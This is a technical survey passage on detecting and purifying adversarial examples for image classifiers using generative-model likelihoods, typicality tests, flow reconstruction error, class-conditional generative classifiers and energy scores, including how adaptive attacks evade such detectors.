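Some generative models can estimate the probability density of a photograph, which nobody can calculate exactly. If off-manifold perturbations make an image far less likely and in-distribution errors do not, this estimate should tell the two apart. *PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) found that faint perturbations make small photographs much less likely under such a model. Later experiments found that the same type of model can rate unrelated images as more likely than its own training data. Attacks designed with a particular detector or image-cleaning defence in mind have also often defeated it.

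### Why likelihood can separate the two kinds of error

Suppose the data follow a Gaussian distribution with a different standard deviation in each direction. A step of length s from the mean, in a direction with standard deviation σ, lowers the log-density by s²/(2σ²). With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a drop of one nat divides the density by e, or about 2.7. As in the earlier example in the plane, a step of 0.1 lowers the log-density by 50 nats in a direction where σ is 0.01. Where σ is 1, the same step lowers it by only 0.005 nats, which reduces the density by half a percent.

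Small changes in many directions can add up to a large drop in log-density. The earlier linear classifier computed its score from one useful coordinate, t, and 700 unused ones. Suppose that t has a standard deviation of 1 and that noise gives each unused coordinate a standard deviation of 0.01. The shortest path from t = 1 to the decision boundary moves every unused coordinate by 0.0125. That is 1.25 standard deviations, which is ordinary for any one coordinate, but the 700 changes together lower the log-density by about 547 nats. The log-density of real inputs has a standard deviation of only about 19 nats, so a likelihood test would easily detect the altered input. The test would miss an error on the manifold at t = 2, because moving there from t = 1 lowers the log-density by only 1.5 nats.

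A random step of the same length as the attack, taken in the unused coordinates, lowers the likelihood about as much as the attack does but barely changes the classifier's score. Likelihood therefore measures how unusual an input is, whether or not the classifier misclassifies it.

### Detecting perturbations with PixelDefend

Song and colleagues estimated likelihoods with a PixelCNN, a generative model that goes through an image row by row and predicts each colour value from the values before it. The likelihood of the whole image X is the product of these predictions:

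p(X) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

Bits per dimension is a more manageable measure than the raw probability p(X). It equals −log₂ p(X) divided by the number of colour values in the image, so fewer bits mean a more likely image. A model that assigned equal probability to all 256 possible values of each colour value would give every image 8 bits per dimension. The PixelCNN gave CIFAR-10 test images an average of 3.0.

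They then compare a new image X′ with the N training images:

p-value = (1 + number of training images with a likelihood no higher than that of X′) / (N + 1).

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. The p-value is 0.01 if 499 of them are no more likely than X′, and about 0.00002 if X′ is less likely than all of them. Flagging images with p-values below 0.01 should raise a false alarm for about 1% of clean images if new clean images have the same distribution of likelihoods as the training images. The p-values of clean test images were almost uniform, so this condition approximately held.

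Song and colleagues applied the test to images that four attacks had altered to fool a ResNet with 92% test accuracy. No colour value changed by more than 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, or about 3%. FGSM takes a single step in a direction that increases the classifier's loss, and BIM takes several smaller ones. DeepFool moves an image toward the nearest decision boundary, and the Carlini–Wagner attack searches for a very small change that fools the classifier. All four attacks lowered the likelihoods, although the PixelCNN was trained without attacked images or any information about the ResNet. The test worked especially well on FGSM and BIM, which make larger changes. The p-values for DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner images also differed significantly from those of clean images, but less strongly.

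The clearest figures are for images with random noise of the same maximum size. A threshold of 4.5 bits per dimension would catch 9,874 of 10,000 noisy images and wrongly flag 175 of the 10,000 clean test images. An increase from 3.0 to 4.5 bits per dimension makes an image about 10¹³⁸⁷ times less likely, because the difference adds up over 3,072 colour values.

The ResNet still classified 87% of the noisy images correctly. This weakens the proposal by Song and colleagues that adversarial examples fool classifiers mainly because training data are absent from low-probability regions. That absence may allow errors, but it does not produce them by itself. They suggest that networks resist random noise because of their design, and they describe a classifier that lacks this resistance. It copies the ResNet's answer for images below 4.5 bits and gives a random label above that. By their estimate,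 it would be right on 90.6% of clean images but only 11.0% of noisy ones, so its almost normal test accuracy would not show how it behaves away from the data.

### Moving an image to a likelier neighbour

PixelDefend also tries to repair attacked images before classifying them. It searches for the most likely nearby image under the model, changing each colour value by no more than a fixed limit, a step Song and colleagues call purification. For CIFAR-10 they set the limit to 16, so if an attack changes each value by at most 8, the original image is always among the candidates. However, the original may not be the most likely candidate, and if the limit were too high, every image would turn into the model's single most likely image.

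An exact search would take too long, and a standard gradient-based search usually made the images less likely. PixelDefend instead goes through the colour values in the PixelCNN's order and replaces each one with the most probable value within the limit, given the values it has already replaced. The resulting images were more likely than the attacked ones but less likely than clean ones.

The table gives the accuracy on CIFAR-10 with attacks limited to 8.

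| Defence of the ResNet | Clean | Random noise | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 87% | 15% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Adversarial training with BIM | 87% | 87% | 52% | 32% | 48% | 42% |
| PixelDefend | 85% | 83% | 46% | 46% | 80% | 78% |
| Adversarial training with FGSM, and selective PixelDefend | 90% | 87% | 70% | 70% | 81% | 80% |

The selective version does not change images that are already likely, which avoids most of the damage to clean images. But Song and colleagues chose its threshold with knowledge of the attacks, so it is less general than the basic version. It also cannot correct errors on images likely enough to pass the threshold. The basic version does change such images, but on clean images it introduced more errors than it removed, reducing accuracy from 92% to 85%.

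These results support the view that the attacks rely on improbable details. If the perturbations had turned one plausible photograph into another, searching for a more likely image nearby would probably not have undone them. But all four attacks were designed against the classifier without accounting for the purifier.

### Foreign images with higher likelihoods

A likelihood test also has to recognise inputs that come from somewhere else entirely. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that it can fail badly at this. They used Glow, a normalizing flow, which is an invertible function f that turns an image x into a code z = f(x) with as many numbers as the image. The codes of training images should follow a standard Gaussian distribution. The log-likelihood of an image is then

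log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det J(x)|,

where the second term measures how much f stretches or compresses space around x.

After training on CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles, Glow assigned CIFAR-10 test images an average of 3.46 bits per dimension and SVHN house numbers only 2.39. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood, so a house number was on average about 10⁹⁹⁴ times as likely under the model as a picture of the kind it was trained on. Images of a single uniform colour had the highest likelihoods, with as little as 0.59 bits per dimension. A model trained on clothing from Fashion-MNIST likewise assigned higher likelihoods to handwritten digits, at 1.83 bits, than to new pictures of clothing, at 2.96.

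PixelCNNs and variational autoencoders had the same problem. PixelDefend's test would therefore give most house numbers high p-values and not flag them. Combining five separately trained flows did not help, and the house numbers had higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images at every stage of training. But a flow trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images.

Nalisnick and colleagues attribute this to the smaller variance of SVHN's house-number images. Suppose the model is a standard Gaussian in 784 dimensions, and the foreign inputs have the same mean but a standard deviation of only 0.5 in each direction. They lie closer to the densest point, so their log-density is on average 784 · (1 − 0.25)/2 = 294 nats higher than that of real inputs. SVHN and CIFAR-10 have similar average pixel values, but SVHN varies less in all three colour channels. Making the images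 greyer reduced their variance and raised their likelihood in both datasets.

The calculation is approximate because it treats the log-density as quadratic and assumes that both datasets have the same mean. It is simplest for flows that stretch space equally everywhere. In the ordinary Glow model, the difference in likelihood came mostly from the stretching term. But the simplified flow also assigned higher likelihood to SVHN, so unequal stretching cannot be the only cause.

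For a standard Gaussian in 784 dimensions, the log-density at the peak is 392 nats higher than at a typical sample. The log-density of samples has a standard deviation of only about 20 nats, so samples almost never come near the peak. A test that rejects only low-likelihood inputs would accept the peak and rate it the most normal input.

### Testing for typical likelihoods

One response is to flag likelihoods that are too high as well as too low. Nalisnick and colleagues developed such a test in 2019, based on the typical set, the region where nearly all samples from a distribution fall. For a batch of M inputs, it computes

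| average of −log p(x) over the batch − H |,

where H is the average of −log p(x) over the training images. It flags the batch if the result exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, they draw many batches from clean images that the model has not seen and choose a value that 99% of them pass.

Larger batches make the test more sensitive because averaging reduces random variation. For the Gaussian in 784 dimensions, the standard deviation falls from about 20 nats for a single input to 4 nats for the average of 25. The table shows how many batches of images unlike the model's training data the test flagged. The test wrongly flagged at most 5% of batches of the type of data the model was trained on.

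| Model and training data | Foreign images | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | SVHN | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| PixelCNN, Fashion-MNIST | MNIST digits | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| PixelCNN, Fashion-MNIST | NotMNIST letters | 1% | 1% | 1% |

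The test solves the original house-number problem, but only for batches of images. This seriously limits its use for detecting attacks, because an attacker may submit one altered image among many ordinary ones.

It also fails when foreign images have normal likelihoods. The PixelCNN's likelihoods for letters and for clothing overlapped almost perfectly, so larger batches made no difference. With Glow trained on the celebrity faces of CelebA, the average for CIFAR-10 images was closer to H than the average for new faces, so no threshold could flag the foreign images and accept the faces. Other types of model had less overlap on the same data, so this failure depends on the model as well as the images.

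A test based on a single number, such as the length of an image's code, can also miss deviations that cancel out. A flow's code for a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 entries and a typical length of about 55. A code with one entry of 55 and zeros everywhere else has that same length, but a standard normal variable practically never reaches 55. Osada, Takahashi and colleagues illustrate this with a five-dimensional example in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-based Penalty*, and find a similar cancellation in real attacks. The codes of Carlini–Wagner images had normal length overall, but when the codes were split into two parts, one part was longer than normal and the other shorter.

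### Reconstruction error and distances between features

Osada and colleagues convert an image to its code and back, then measure how much the result differs from the original. This uses information that is lost when the code is reduced to its length. The function is invertible, so the difference would be zero if the computer didn't round its numbers. The rounding error grows if the function stretches space strongly near the input. They argue that this stretching happens just off the data manifold, where the density changes abruptly. They also shift each code slightly before converting it back, and shift it more the further its length is from the typical length, so atypical images come back with a larger error.

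They report the AUROC, the probability that a random attacked image gets a higher score than a random clean one. An uninformative score would have an AUROC of 50%. The table covers CIFAR-10 images and two attacks, PGD and Carlini–Wagner, each at two strengths. PGD takes many small gradient steps, and its strength is the maximum change it can make to each colour value. The strength of the Carlini–Wagner attack is the confidence it aims for in the wrong answer.

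| Score | PGD, 2/256 | PGD, 8/256 | Carlini–Wagner, 0 | Carlini–Wagner, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, adjusted for image complexity | 61% | 99% | 51% | 53% |
| Typicality of the code's length | 75% | 99% | 51% | 54% |
| Reconstruction error of an autoencoder | 51% | 62% | 50% | 50% |
| Reconstruction error of the flow | 92% | 95% | 96% | 95% |
| The same, with the typicality shift | 92% | 99.9% | 95% | 95% |

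The likelihood and typicality scores detected the stronger PGD attack almost perfectly but were no better than guessing on the weaker Carlini–Wagner attack. The flow's reconstruction error worked on all four attacks. On full-size ImageNet photographs, the version with the typicality shift still ranked the attacked image as more suspicious than the clean one in 94 to 97% of comparisons.

The reason for this success is less certain than the result. Part of the signal comes from rounding error, so the signal's size should depend on the precision of the computer's arithmetic. A large error on an attacked image therefore does not directly measure the image's distance from the manifold. Osada and colleagues did not try to detect on-manifold examples, and they acknowledge that an attack producing typical images on the manifold would be hard to detect.

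A detector can also look for unusual values inside a network instead of in the pixels. In *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) estimate the mean and variation of the features that a pretrained network computes for clean images. They then measure the squared Mahalanobis distance from that mean to a new input's features. In one dimension this is s²/σ², or twice the loss of log-density in the Gaussian example, so a step of 0.1 where σ is 0.01 gives a squared distance of 100. If the clean images belong to several classes, the score is the distance to the nearest class.

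The method can tolerate some contaminated images in the clean sample because it gives outliers less weight when estimating the variation. But Zhang and colleagues train the final decision rule on the scores of both clean and attacked examples, so its threshold may work better on those attacks than on new ones.

### Attacks that take the defence into account

The results so far come from attacks that ignore the defence, whereas an adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of it. Song and colleagues tried to attack PixelDefend and its classifier together, but their attack produced no useful perturbations. They took this as evidence that such attacks are hard to find. They also argued that a change that fools either the PixelCNN or the classifier is unlikely to fool the other, because the two were trained separately.

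A failed attack is weak evidence of robustness, because a better attack may succeed. Song and colleagues note that Carlini and Wagner bypassed an earlier group of detectors in 2017. Jang, Jha and Jha (2019) reported in *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses* that attacks still worked against PixelDefend and other defences built on generative models.

They also identify a weakness that better training cannot remove. Many generators turn codes from a single Gaussian distribution into images through a continuous function, so they cannot produce two separate groups of images without also producing images between them. In the example in the plane, such a generator that reaches both stretches of real inputs must also reach the gap between them, from −1 to 1. A purifier that moves each input to the nearest point the generator can produce might then move (0.2,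 0.1) to (0.2, 0), where no real input occurs.

Jang and colleagues prove a version of this for probability densities. Under their assumptions, if the data form more separate groups than there are Gaussian distributions supplying the codes, some points have substantial density under the generator but not under the true distribution. They recommend using as many Gaussians as there are groups. That would remove this mismatch, but the generator could still be wrong within each group.

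Most recent purifiers use diffusion models. They add random noise to the image and then remove it step by step, rather than searching for the likeliest neighbour. The noise masks the perturbation, and the denoising restores a natural-looking picture. Stronger purification removes more of the attack but also more of the original image, the same trade-off as with PixelDefend's limit on colour changes.

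Diffusion purifiers can look very effective against attacks that are not adapted to them. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) tested a purifier against such an attack. The classifier's accuracy on attacked images was 0% without purification and 65.6% with it. Its accuracy on purified clean images was 69.0%, so with purification the attack lowered accuracy by only 3.4 percentage points.

*Keep It Real* (2025) reports much lower accuracy under an adaptive attack. It tested a system with a different diffusion purifier on 64 images that the system had initially classified correctly. Under the attack, the system classified 28.1% of them correctly on average and 21.9% at the lowest point. The average is uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way because there were so few images. An earlier attempt by the same researchers had left accuracy at 69%. They concluded that the earlier attack had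 failed, but someone who stopped there might have reported the system as robust.

Evaluations in 2026 take this problem into account. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites several studies showing that AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, overestimates the robustness of diffusion purifiers, so its main test uses a stronger attack that accounts for the purifier's randomness. *NADD* (2026) also uses adaptive attacks and warns that some ways of estimating a purifier's gradients overstate its robustness. These tests require so much computation that *NADD* reports robust accuracy on only 512 images. If the true accuracy were 50%, a sample of that size would have a margin of error of about four percentage points, so small differences between purifiers could be due to chance.

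A detector can be useful even if an attacker can evade it, because evading it may limit the damage the attack does. *Attacking the Trusted Imagination* (2026) studies a robot's world model, which predicts future video frames before the robot acts. A detector based on the model's denoising separated clean from corrupted predictions with an AUROC of 0.89 for the smallest perturbations and 1.00 for larger ones. An adaptive attacker could push the AUROC below 0.5, but doing so reduced the damage to the predictions from 0.279 to 0.064 on the paper's scale.

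This compromise protects a classifier less. An attacker only needs the classifier to output a wrong label, and Stutz and colleagues found that classifiers also make errors on the data manifold. Forcing attacks to stay close to real data would make them harder to find and might require larger changes, but it would not prevent them.

### What a low or a normal likelihood shows

A low likelihood means that the input is unusual under the model compared with its training data. If clean test images have uniform p-values, a p-value of 0.01 means that only about 1% of clean inputs would look at least as unusual. This is evidence that the input came from a different source, but it does not prove an attack, since the cause could equally be sensor noise, a new camera or a rare but legitimate picture. A low likelihood also does not show that the classifier is wrong, as the ResNet classified 87% of noisy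 images correctly.

If attacks are rare, most alarms will be false. Suppose one input in a thousand has been attacked, and the attacks are as easy to detect as random noise was for the PixelCNN. Among 100,000 inputs, the 4.5-bit threshold would flag about 99 attacked images and 1,750 clean ones, so about 5% of the alarms would be genuine.

If a classifier misclassifies an image, a low likelihood could mean either that a perturbation moved the image off the manifold or that the image is a rare point on it. Someone who also has the unperturbed image can compare the two likelihoods. Both images show the same scene, so a large drop cannot come from a difference in subject, such as a lawn versus a blank wall. It suggests that the perturbation added something real images rarely contain.

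A normal likelihood means only that this test found nothing unusual. The input may still be unlike the training data, as the letters were for the model trained on clothing, or it may come from an attack that the score misses. A test that looks only for low likelihoods will also pass inputs with far higher likelihoods than real ones. So before treating a misclassified image with a normal likelihood as an in-distribution adversarial example, someone has to check that it is the kind of image the classifier should handle and that its true label is clear.

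A normal likelihood also does not make the classifier's answer reliable. With 92% accuracy, the ResNet misclassified about 800 of the 10,000 clean test images, but only 175 of the 10,000 had more than 4.5 bits per dimension. Even if the ResNet misclassified all 175, about 625 of its errors, or 78%, would pass the test. PixelCNN's likelihood does not depend on the label, so it cannot show that the classifier has labeled an ordinary picture of a dog "cat". A model that estimates how likely the image is given each class could, in principle, reveal the mismatch.

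## Class-conditional generative models as classifiers and detectors

A class-conditional generative model estimates p(x | y), the density of an image x among images of class y. An ordinary picture of a dog labelled "cat" is common under the overall likelihood p(x) but unusual under p(x | y). Researchers have used such models to classify images and to detect errors. The models did fairly well on handwritten digits but much worse on photographs, partly because the label changes an image's likelihood very little.

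### From class densities to labels

A generative classifier learns p(x | y) for each class and applies Bayes' rule:

p(y | x) = p(x | y) · p(y) / p(x), where p(x) = Σ p(x | y′) · p(y′) over all classes y′.

A class-conditional generative classifier picks the class y with the largest joint density p(x, y) = p(x | y) · p(y). An ordinary (discriminative) classifier learns p(y | x) directly and does not have to model how common x is.

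In the earlier example, moving the "plus" input (1.5, 0) down to (1.5, −0.2) changes the output of the rule based on x₁ + 10·x₂ to "minus". A generative classifier with the correct densities still classifies the input as "plus", because no "minus" input has x₁ = 1.5. It can also reject the input as improbable, since the move lowers the log-density by 200 nats if the vertical noise has a standard deviation of 0.01.

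The class densities can also be used to detect the mistake of the other rule, which has its threshold at 1.05 and labels (1.02, 0) "minus". The point has a normal overall density, but its density among "minus" inputs is zero.

This second check is much weaker when a generative classifier applies it to its own answers. The classifier picks the label ŷ with the largest joint density, which must be at least the average over the C classes. Therefore

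log p(x) − log C ≤ log p(x, ŷ) ≤ log p(x).

With ten classes, an image's marginal log-density and its joint log-density with the predicted class differ by at most 2.3 nats. Checking the joint density can still help if each class has its own threshold. Suppose typical images have a log-density of −100 in class A and −200 in class B. An image at −150 is unremarkable overall but suspicious if the classifier assigns it to A.

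### Robustness on digits and small photographs

Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, compared seven models that connect an image x, its label y and a latent code z in different ways, each trained as a variational autoencoder. In four, the density of the image affects the predicted label. Two are purely discriminative, and DFZ is in between, because it models the image but predicts the label directly from x and z. They also tested a Bayesian neural network, which averages the predictions of randomly thinned copies of one network.

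The table shows accuracy under the many-step PGD attack. Pixel values range from 0 to 1, and the attack could change each pixel by up to 0.2 on MNIST and 0.05 on CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes and frogs. "Detected" is the share of successful attacks that the joint-density check caught, using thresholds that wrongly flag 5% of clean training images.

| Model | Structure | MNIST accuracy | MNIST detected | Photograph accuracy | Photograph detected |
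|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBZ | p(z) p(y∣z) p(x∣z) | 57% | 66% | 84% | 17% |
| GBY | p(y) p(z∣y) p(x∣z) | 36% | 79% | 67% | 9% |
| GFZ | p(z) p(y∣z) p(x∣z,y) | 38% | 77% | 68% | 6% |
| GFY | p(y) p(z∣y) p(x∣z,y) | 27% | 92% | 68% | 8% |
| DFZ | p(z) p(x∣z) p(y∣z,x) | 1% | 58% | 0.4% | 6% |
| DBX | p(x) p(z∣x) p(y∣z) | 18% | – | 4% | – |
| DFX | p(x) p(z∣x) p(y∣z,x) | 0.7% | – | 0.3% | – |
| Bayesian network | p(y∣x) | 12% | – | 20% | – |

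The generative models resisted the attack much better on both datasets. But on photographs, the detector flagged successful attacks hardly more often than clean images. Li and colleagues attribute this to their models measuring errors pixel by pixel, which works poorly for natural images.

The CIFAR-10 experiments used only aeroplanes and frogs because GFZ and GFY classified fewer than half of clean images correctly when choosing among all ten classes. Even on those two classes, the generative models had a clean accuracy of 89 to 92%, compared with 95 to 97% for the other models.

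The Carlini–Wagner attack often turned a "4" into a shape between a "4" and a "9". If people are also unsure which digit it is, the image does not meet the label condition for an adversarial example. A third detector, which compares the predicted probabilities with their averages for the chosen class, caught 85 to 96% of the successful attacks on the generative models.

A classifier can appear robust merely because its gradients are useless to an attacker. To check for this, Li and colleagues ran an attack that estimates gradients from the classifier's outputs. On MNIST, at a perturbation limit of 0.3, GBZ kept 79% accuracy under this attack and 30% under PGD, which uses the true gradients. This suggests that the true gradients were useful to an attacker.

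But the models also hinder attacks by drawing random latent codes for every prediction, and PGD did not account for this randomness. An attack that did lowered GBZ's accuracy at a limit of 0.2 from 57% to 35.5%, so the table overstates the models' robustness.

Li and colleagues also attacked the classifier and the detector together, using a parameter λ to set how much weight the attack gave to avoiding detection. With λ = 1, the attack fooled GBZ on 28.8% of digits, and the detector missed 77.6% of these. Together, these rates mean that about 22% of all digits were misclassified without detection, compared with 6% when the attack ignored the detector. The attack therefore often broke both, although Li and colleagues concluded that it could not because avoiding detection made it less successful against the classifier.

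On aeroplanes and frogs, with changes of up to 0.1, the same calculation gives 38% for GBZ and 70% for GBY. Li and colleagues suspect that the attack found a "hole" near the model's manifold, where the model assigns high density to images unlike real ones.

On all ten CIFAR-10 classes, modelling the features that a pretrained network computes worked better than modelling the pixels. Under adversarial changes of up to 0.02, the pretrained network had an accuracy of 0.6%, compared with 38% for GBZ on features from one of the network's middle layers. The detector caught 60% of the successful attacks on GBZ. However, a density over features cannot detect changes to an image that don't alter those features.

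None of these comparisons included an adversarially trained network. *Generative Robust Classification* (2022) compares a generative classifier with an ordinary one trained to resist attacks. The generative classifier was slightly more accurate under attack (72.3% versus 70.2%) but less accurate on clean inputs (88.1% versus 90.8%).

### Why the label barely affects the likelihood

In *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) tested generative classifiers on all ten CIFAR-10 classes. They used a version of Glow, the invertible model from the previous section, with a separate Gaussian distribution of codes for each class. When trained only to maximise likelihood, this model correctly classified 97% of MNIST digits but only 57% of CIFAR-10 images.

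The reason lies in how the training objective divides:

−log p(x, y) = −log p(x) − log p(y | x).

The first term measures how well the model predicts the image, and the second how well it predicts the label. A model that ignores the image and gives every class the same probability has a second term of log C. For ten classes this is 2.3 nats, or 3.3 bits, which is about 0.001 bits per dimension when divided by the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image. Learning to classify perfectly would therefore improve the likelihood too little to show in scores rounded to two decimal places.

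Fetaya and colleagues found that giving the label more weight raised Glow's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 83% but worsened its likelihood. The effect was larger for a conditional PixelCNN++, a later version of PixelCNN. Its accuracy rose from 25% to 86%, while its likelihood worsened from 3.05 to 3.34 bits per dimension. Over a whole image, that increase is more than 250 times the information in the label.

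The same imbalance makes wrong labels hard to detect. A model gives the correct one of ten classes a probability of 99.999% if the image's log-density under that class is about 14 nats higher than under each of the others. The log-likelihood of a whole CIFAR-10 image is several thousand nats in magnitude, and it varies between images by much more than 14 nats.

Fetaya and colleagues compared each test image's likelihood under its correct class with its likelihood under the most probable wrong class, and found that the model could not identify wrongly labelled images as outliers, even when it classified them confidently and correctly. A fixed threshold on p(x | "cat") would therefore miss most pictures of dogs. Comparing p(x | "cat") with p(x | "dog") for the same picture removes the variation between images, but this amounts to using a second classifier, which can make its own mistakes.

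### Attacked and ambiguous images

Fetaya and colleagues also tested whether their models could reject attacked images. They used the Carlini–Wagner attack and the boundary attack, which needs no gradients. The boundary attack starts from a real image of another class and moves toward the image under attack, staying where the classifier is wrong and the detector does not reject the image.

The table gives the share of images on which each attack fooled the classifier without being detected. The figures are for the version of Glow that gave the label more weight. Each change to an image had a total length of at most 1.5 on MNIST and 0.13 on CIFAR-10.

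| Data | Attack | Attack ignores detector | Attack targets detector too |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner | 0% | 17% |
| MNIST | Boundary attack | 43% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner | 0% | 6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Boundary attack | 67% | 100% |

Someone who tested only the Carlini–Wagner attack might have thought both detectors worked. The 0% for the boundary attack on MNIST is also misleading, because the simpler version of the attack evaded the same detector on 43% of digits.

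Fetaya and colleagues blended pairs of real images from different classes, using αx₁ + (1 − α)x₀ with α going from 0 to 1, to find out why the targeted boundary attack worked only on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, likelihood dropped along the path between the two digits, and the detector accepted every blend for only 0.5% of 1,487 pairs. On CIFAR-10, blends had slightly higher likelihood on average than real images. The detector accepted every blend for all 1,179 pairs, even though its threshold rejected 21% of real test images.

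An attack can therefore move from one class to another on CIFAR-10 without passing through a region of low likelihood. Blending may raise likelihood because it reduces contrast, and reducing contrast also raised likelihood in the experiments by Nalisnick and colleagues.

CIFAR-10 is harder to classify than MNIST, so poor classification could also have explained the difference. Fetaya and colleagues tested this by placing MNIST digits on backgrounds made from CIFAR-10 images. The model still classified 98% of the new images correctly, but its blends behaved as they had on CIFAR-10. They conclude that generative classifiers fail when most of the variation in an image is unrelated to its class. The digit determines most of the pixels in an MNIST image, whereas photographs of cats vary widely in pose, lighting and background.

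### The annulus counterexample

Fetaya and colleagues use two classes whose distributions they know exactly to show that a generative model can be close to the true distribution and still have these problems. Gilmer and colleagues had found errors on spheres where the true density is the same everywhere. Fetaya and colleagues object that a generative classifier might still detect such errors if it assigns them low density, so they construct a case in which it assigns them high density.

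The inputs have d dimensions, and the two classes are equally frequent. An annulus is the region between two spheres with the same centre.

- Class 0 falls in the ball of radius 1 with a small probability λ₁, and otherwise in the annulus from radius 1 to 1 + Δ.
- Class 1 falls in the same ball with an even smaller probability λ₂, and otherwise in the annulus from radius 2 to 3.

Inputs are spread evenly within each region. The model has the correct distribution for class 1, but it spreads class 0 evenly over the whole ball of radius 1 + Δ.

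Take d = 500, Δ = 0.1, λ₁ = 10⁻⁴ and λ₂ = 10⁻⁶. Volume grows as the 500th power of the radius, so the ball of radius 1.1 has about 5 × 10²⁰ times the volume of the ball of radius 1. The model therefore puts only 2 × 10⁻²¹ of class 0 in the inner ball, where the true share is 10⁻⁴. This changes the most probable class there:

- true probability of class 0 = λ₁/(λ₁ + λ₂) ≈ 99%
- model's probability of class 0 = 1/(1 + λ₂(1 + Δ)ᵈ) ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁵

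The model assigns almost all the probability to the wrong class throughout the inner ball. But only one real input in 20,000 falls there, so the model's accuracy is nearly perfect. Its distribution is also very close to the true one. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average difference in log-density over inputs from one of the two distributions, is below 0.005 nats in both directions. For comparison, rounding the log-likelihood of a CIFAR-10 image to the nearest 0.01 bits per dimension can change it by up to about 11 nats.

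Almost half of all inputs belong to class 0 and lie in its annulus. The model classifies them correctly, but each is at most 0.1 from the inner ball. If one is moved straight inward, the model classifies it as class 1 with near certainty, although its true label is almost certainly still class 0. The move also raises the input's density under the model by a factor of about 5 × 10¹⁴, so a detector that rejects only low-density inputs will accept it.

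Fetaya and colleagues can make the divergence and the required step as small as they like by increasing d. Their formal result guarantees such errors for more than a third of inputs. It rules out any general proof that a model close to the true distribution must be robust, but it does not show that photographs have this geometry.

In this counterexample, a detector would still catch the attack if it rejected inputs with unusually high density for the predicted class, as well as those with unusually low density. With the numbers above, an attacked input has a log-density among class 1 inputs that is about 535 nats higher than normal. The detector would also reject the few real inputs in the inner ball.

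These errors are in-distribution in that the true density is high where they occur, but real inputs rarely fall there because the inner ball has so little volume.

### Diffusion models as classifiers

A diffusion model can act as a generative classifier if its denoising depends on a class label. The classifier adds random noise to an image and runs the model once for each label to predict that noise. It repeats this with different noise and picks the label with the smallest average error. With suitable weights for the different noise levels, these errors give a lower bound on log p(x | y), so the method approximately applies Bayes' rule. *Score-Based Generative Classifiers* (2021) is an early work on classifying with such models.

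Here too, the label has only a small effect on likelihood, so variation in prediction error due to the image and the noise can hide the difference between labels. Using the same noise for every label cancels much of this variation, but with 100 noise samples and ten labels, classifying one image still takes 1,000 runs of the network.

The randomness also makes robustness hard to measure, as it did for the models of Li and colleagues and for diffusion purifiers. An attack computed on one noise sample may fail when the classifier draws a different one, but an attack on the average over many samples might succeed. The annulus counterexample also applies to diffusion models, because it depends only on the densities, not on how a model computes them.

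### Reading a density out of an ordinary classifier

An ordinary classifier has no separate model of images, but it is possible to calculate something like a density from its outputs. For each class k, the classifier computes a score s_k(x), called a logit, and it gives that class a probability proportional to exp(s_k(x)). Beadini and Masi (2023), in *Exploring the Connection between Robust and Generative Models*, follow earlier work in treating exp(s_k(x)) as an unnormalised joint density of the image and the class. Summing over the classes gives an unnormalised density for the image, and its negative logarithm is the energy:

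E(x) = −log Σ exp(s_k(x)).

Low energy means high density under this interpretation. Beadini and Masi attacked a standard network with PGD, changing each colour value by at most 8/255. The attacked images had much lower energy than clean ones, and more attack steps lowered it further. By this measure, adversarial examples were more likely than real photographs, whereas Song and colleagues, using a PixelCNN, had found them less likely.

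The classifier's training loss helps explain this result. For an image x with label y, the loss is −s_y(x) − E(x), where E(x) is the energy. An untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong answer, tries to increase this loss and can do so by lowering the energy. Mirza, Briglia and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models*, report the opposite effect for targeted attacks, which aim for a particular wrong class t. These attacks try to reduce −s_t(x) − E(x), and raising the energy helps them do so.

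The results for the PixelCNN and the classifier are compatible because they concern different densities. Training a PixelCNN raises the probability it assigns to real images, and its probabilities must add up to 1, so other images must lose probability. Training a classifier constrains only the differences between its scores. Labels alone do not determine an image's energy, because adding 50 to every score for that image would lower its energy by 50 without changing its class probabilities.

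Energy can be misleading, as the rule based on s = x₁ + 10·x₂ in the plane shows. Suppose a classifier gives "plus" a score of s/2 and "minus" a score of −s/2. The energy is −0.8 at (1, 0), where real inputs occur, and −4.5 at (1, −1), far off the data manifold, so the implied density is about 40 times higher off the manifold. When Mirza and colleagues describe attacked images as "much more in-distribution", they mean according to the model's density, so their result does not show that those images lie inside the data distribution.

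Energy can still help detect attacks. Beadini and Masi flagged images with unusually low energy, which caught 98.4% of PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 with 1.6% false alarms, and 85% of attacks by a stronger variant with 1.2% false alarms. They then evaded their own detector by adding a term to the attack to keep the energy high. The new attack still reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero, and the energies of attacked and clean images largely overlapped.

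Energy detection may also be less useful for adversarially trained networks. Mirza and colleagues found that the difference in energy between clean and attacked images was smaller in more robust networks.

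## Searching a generative model for misclassified inputs

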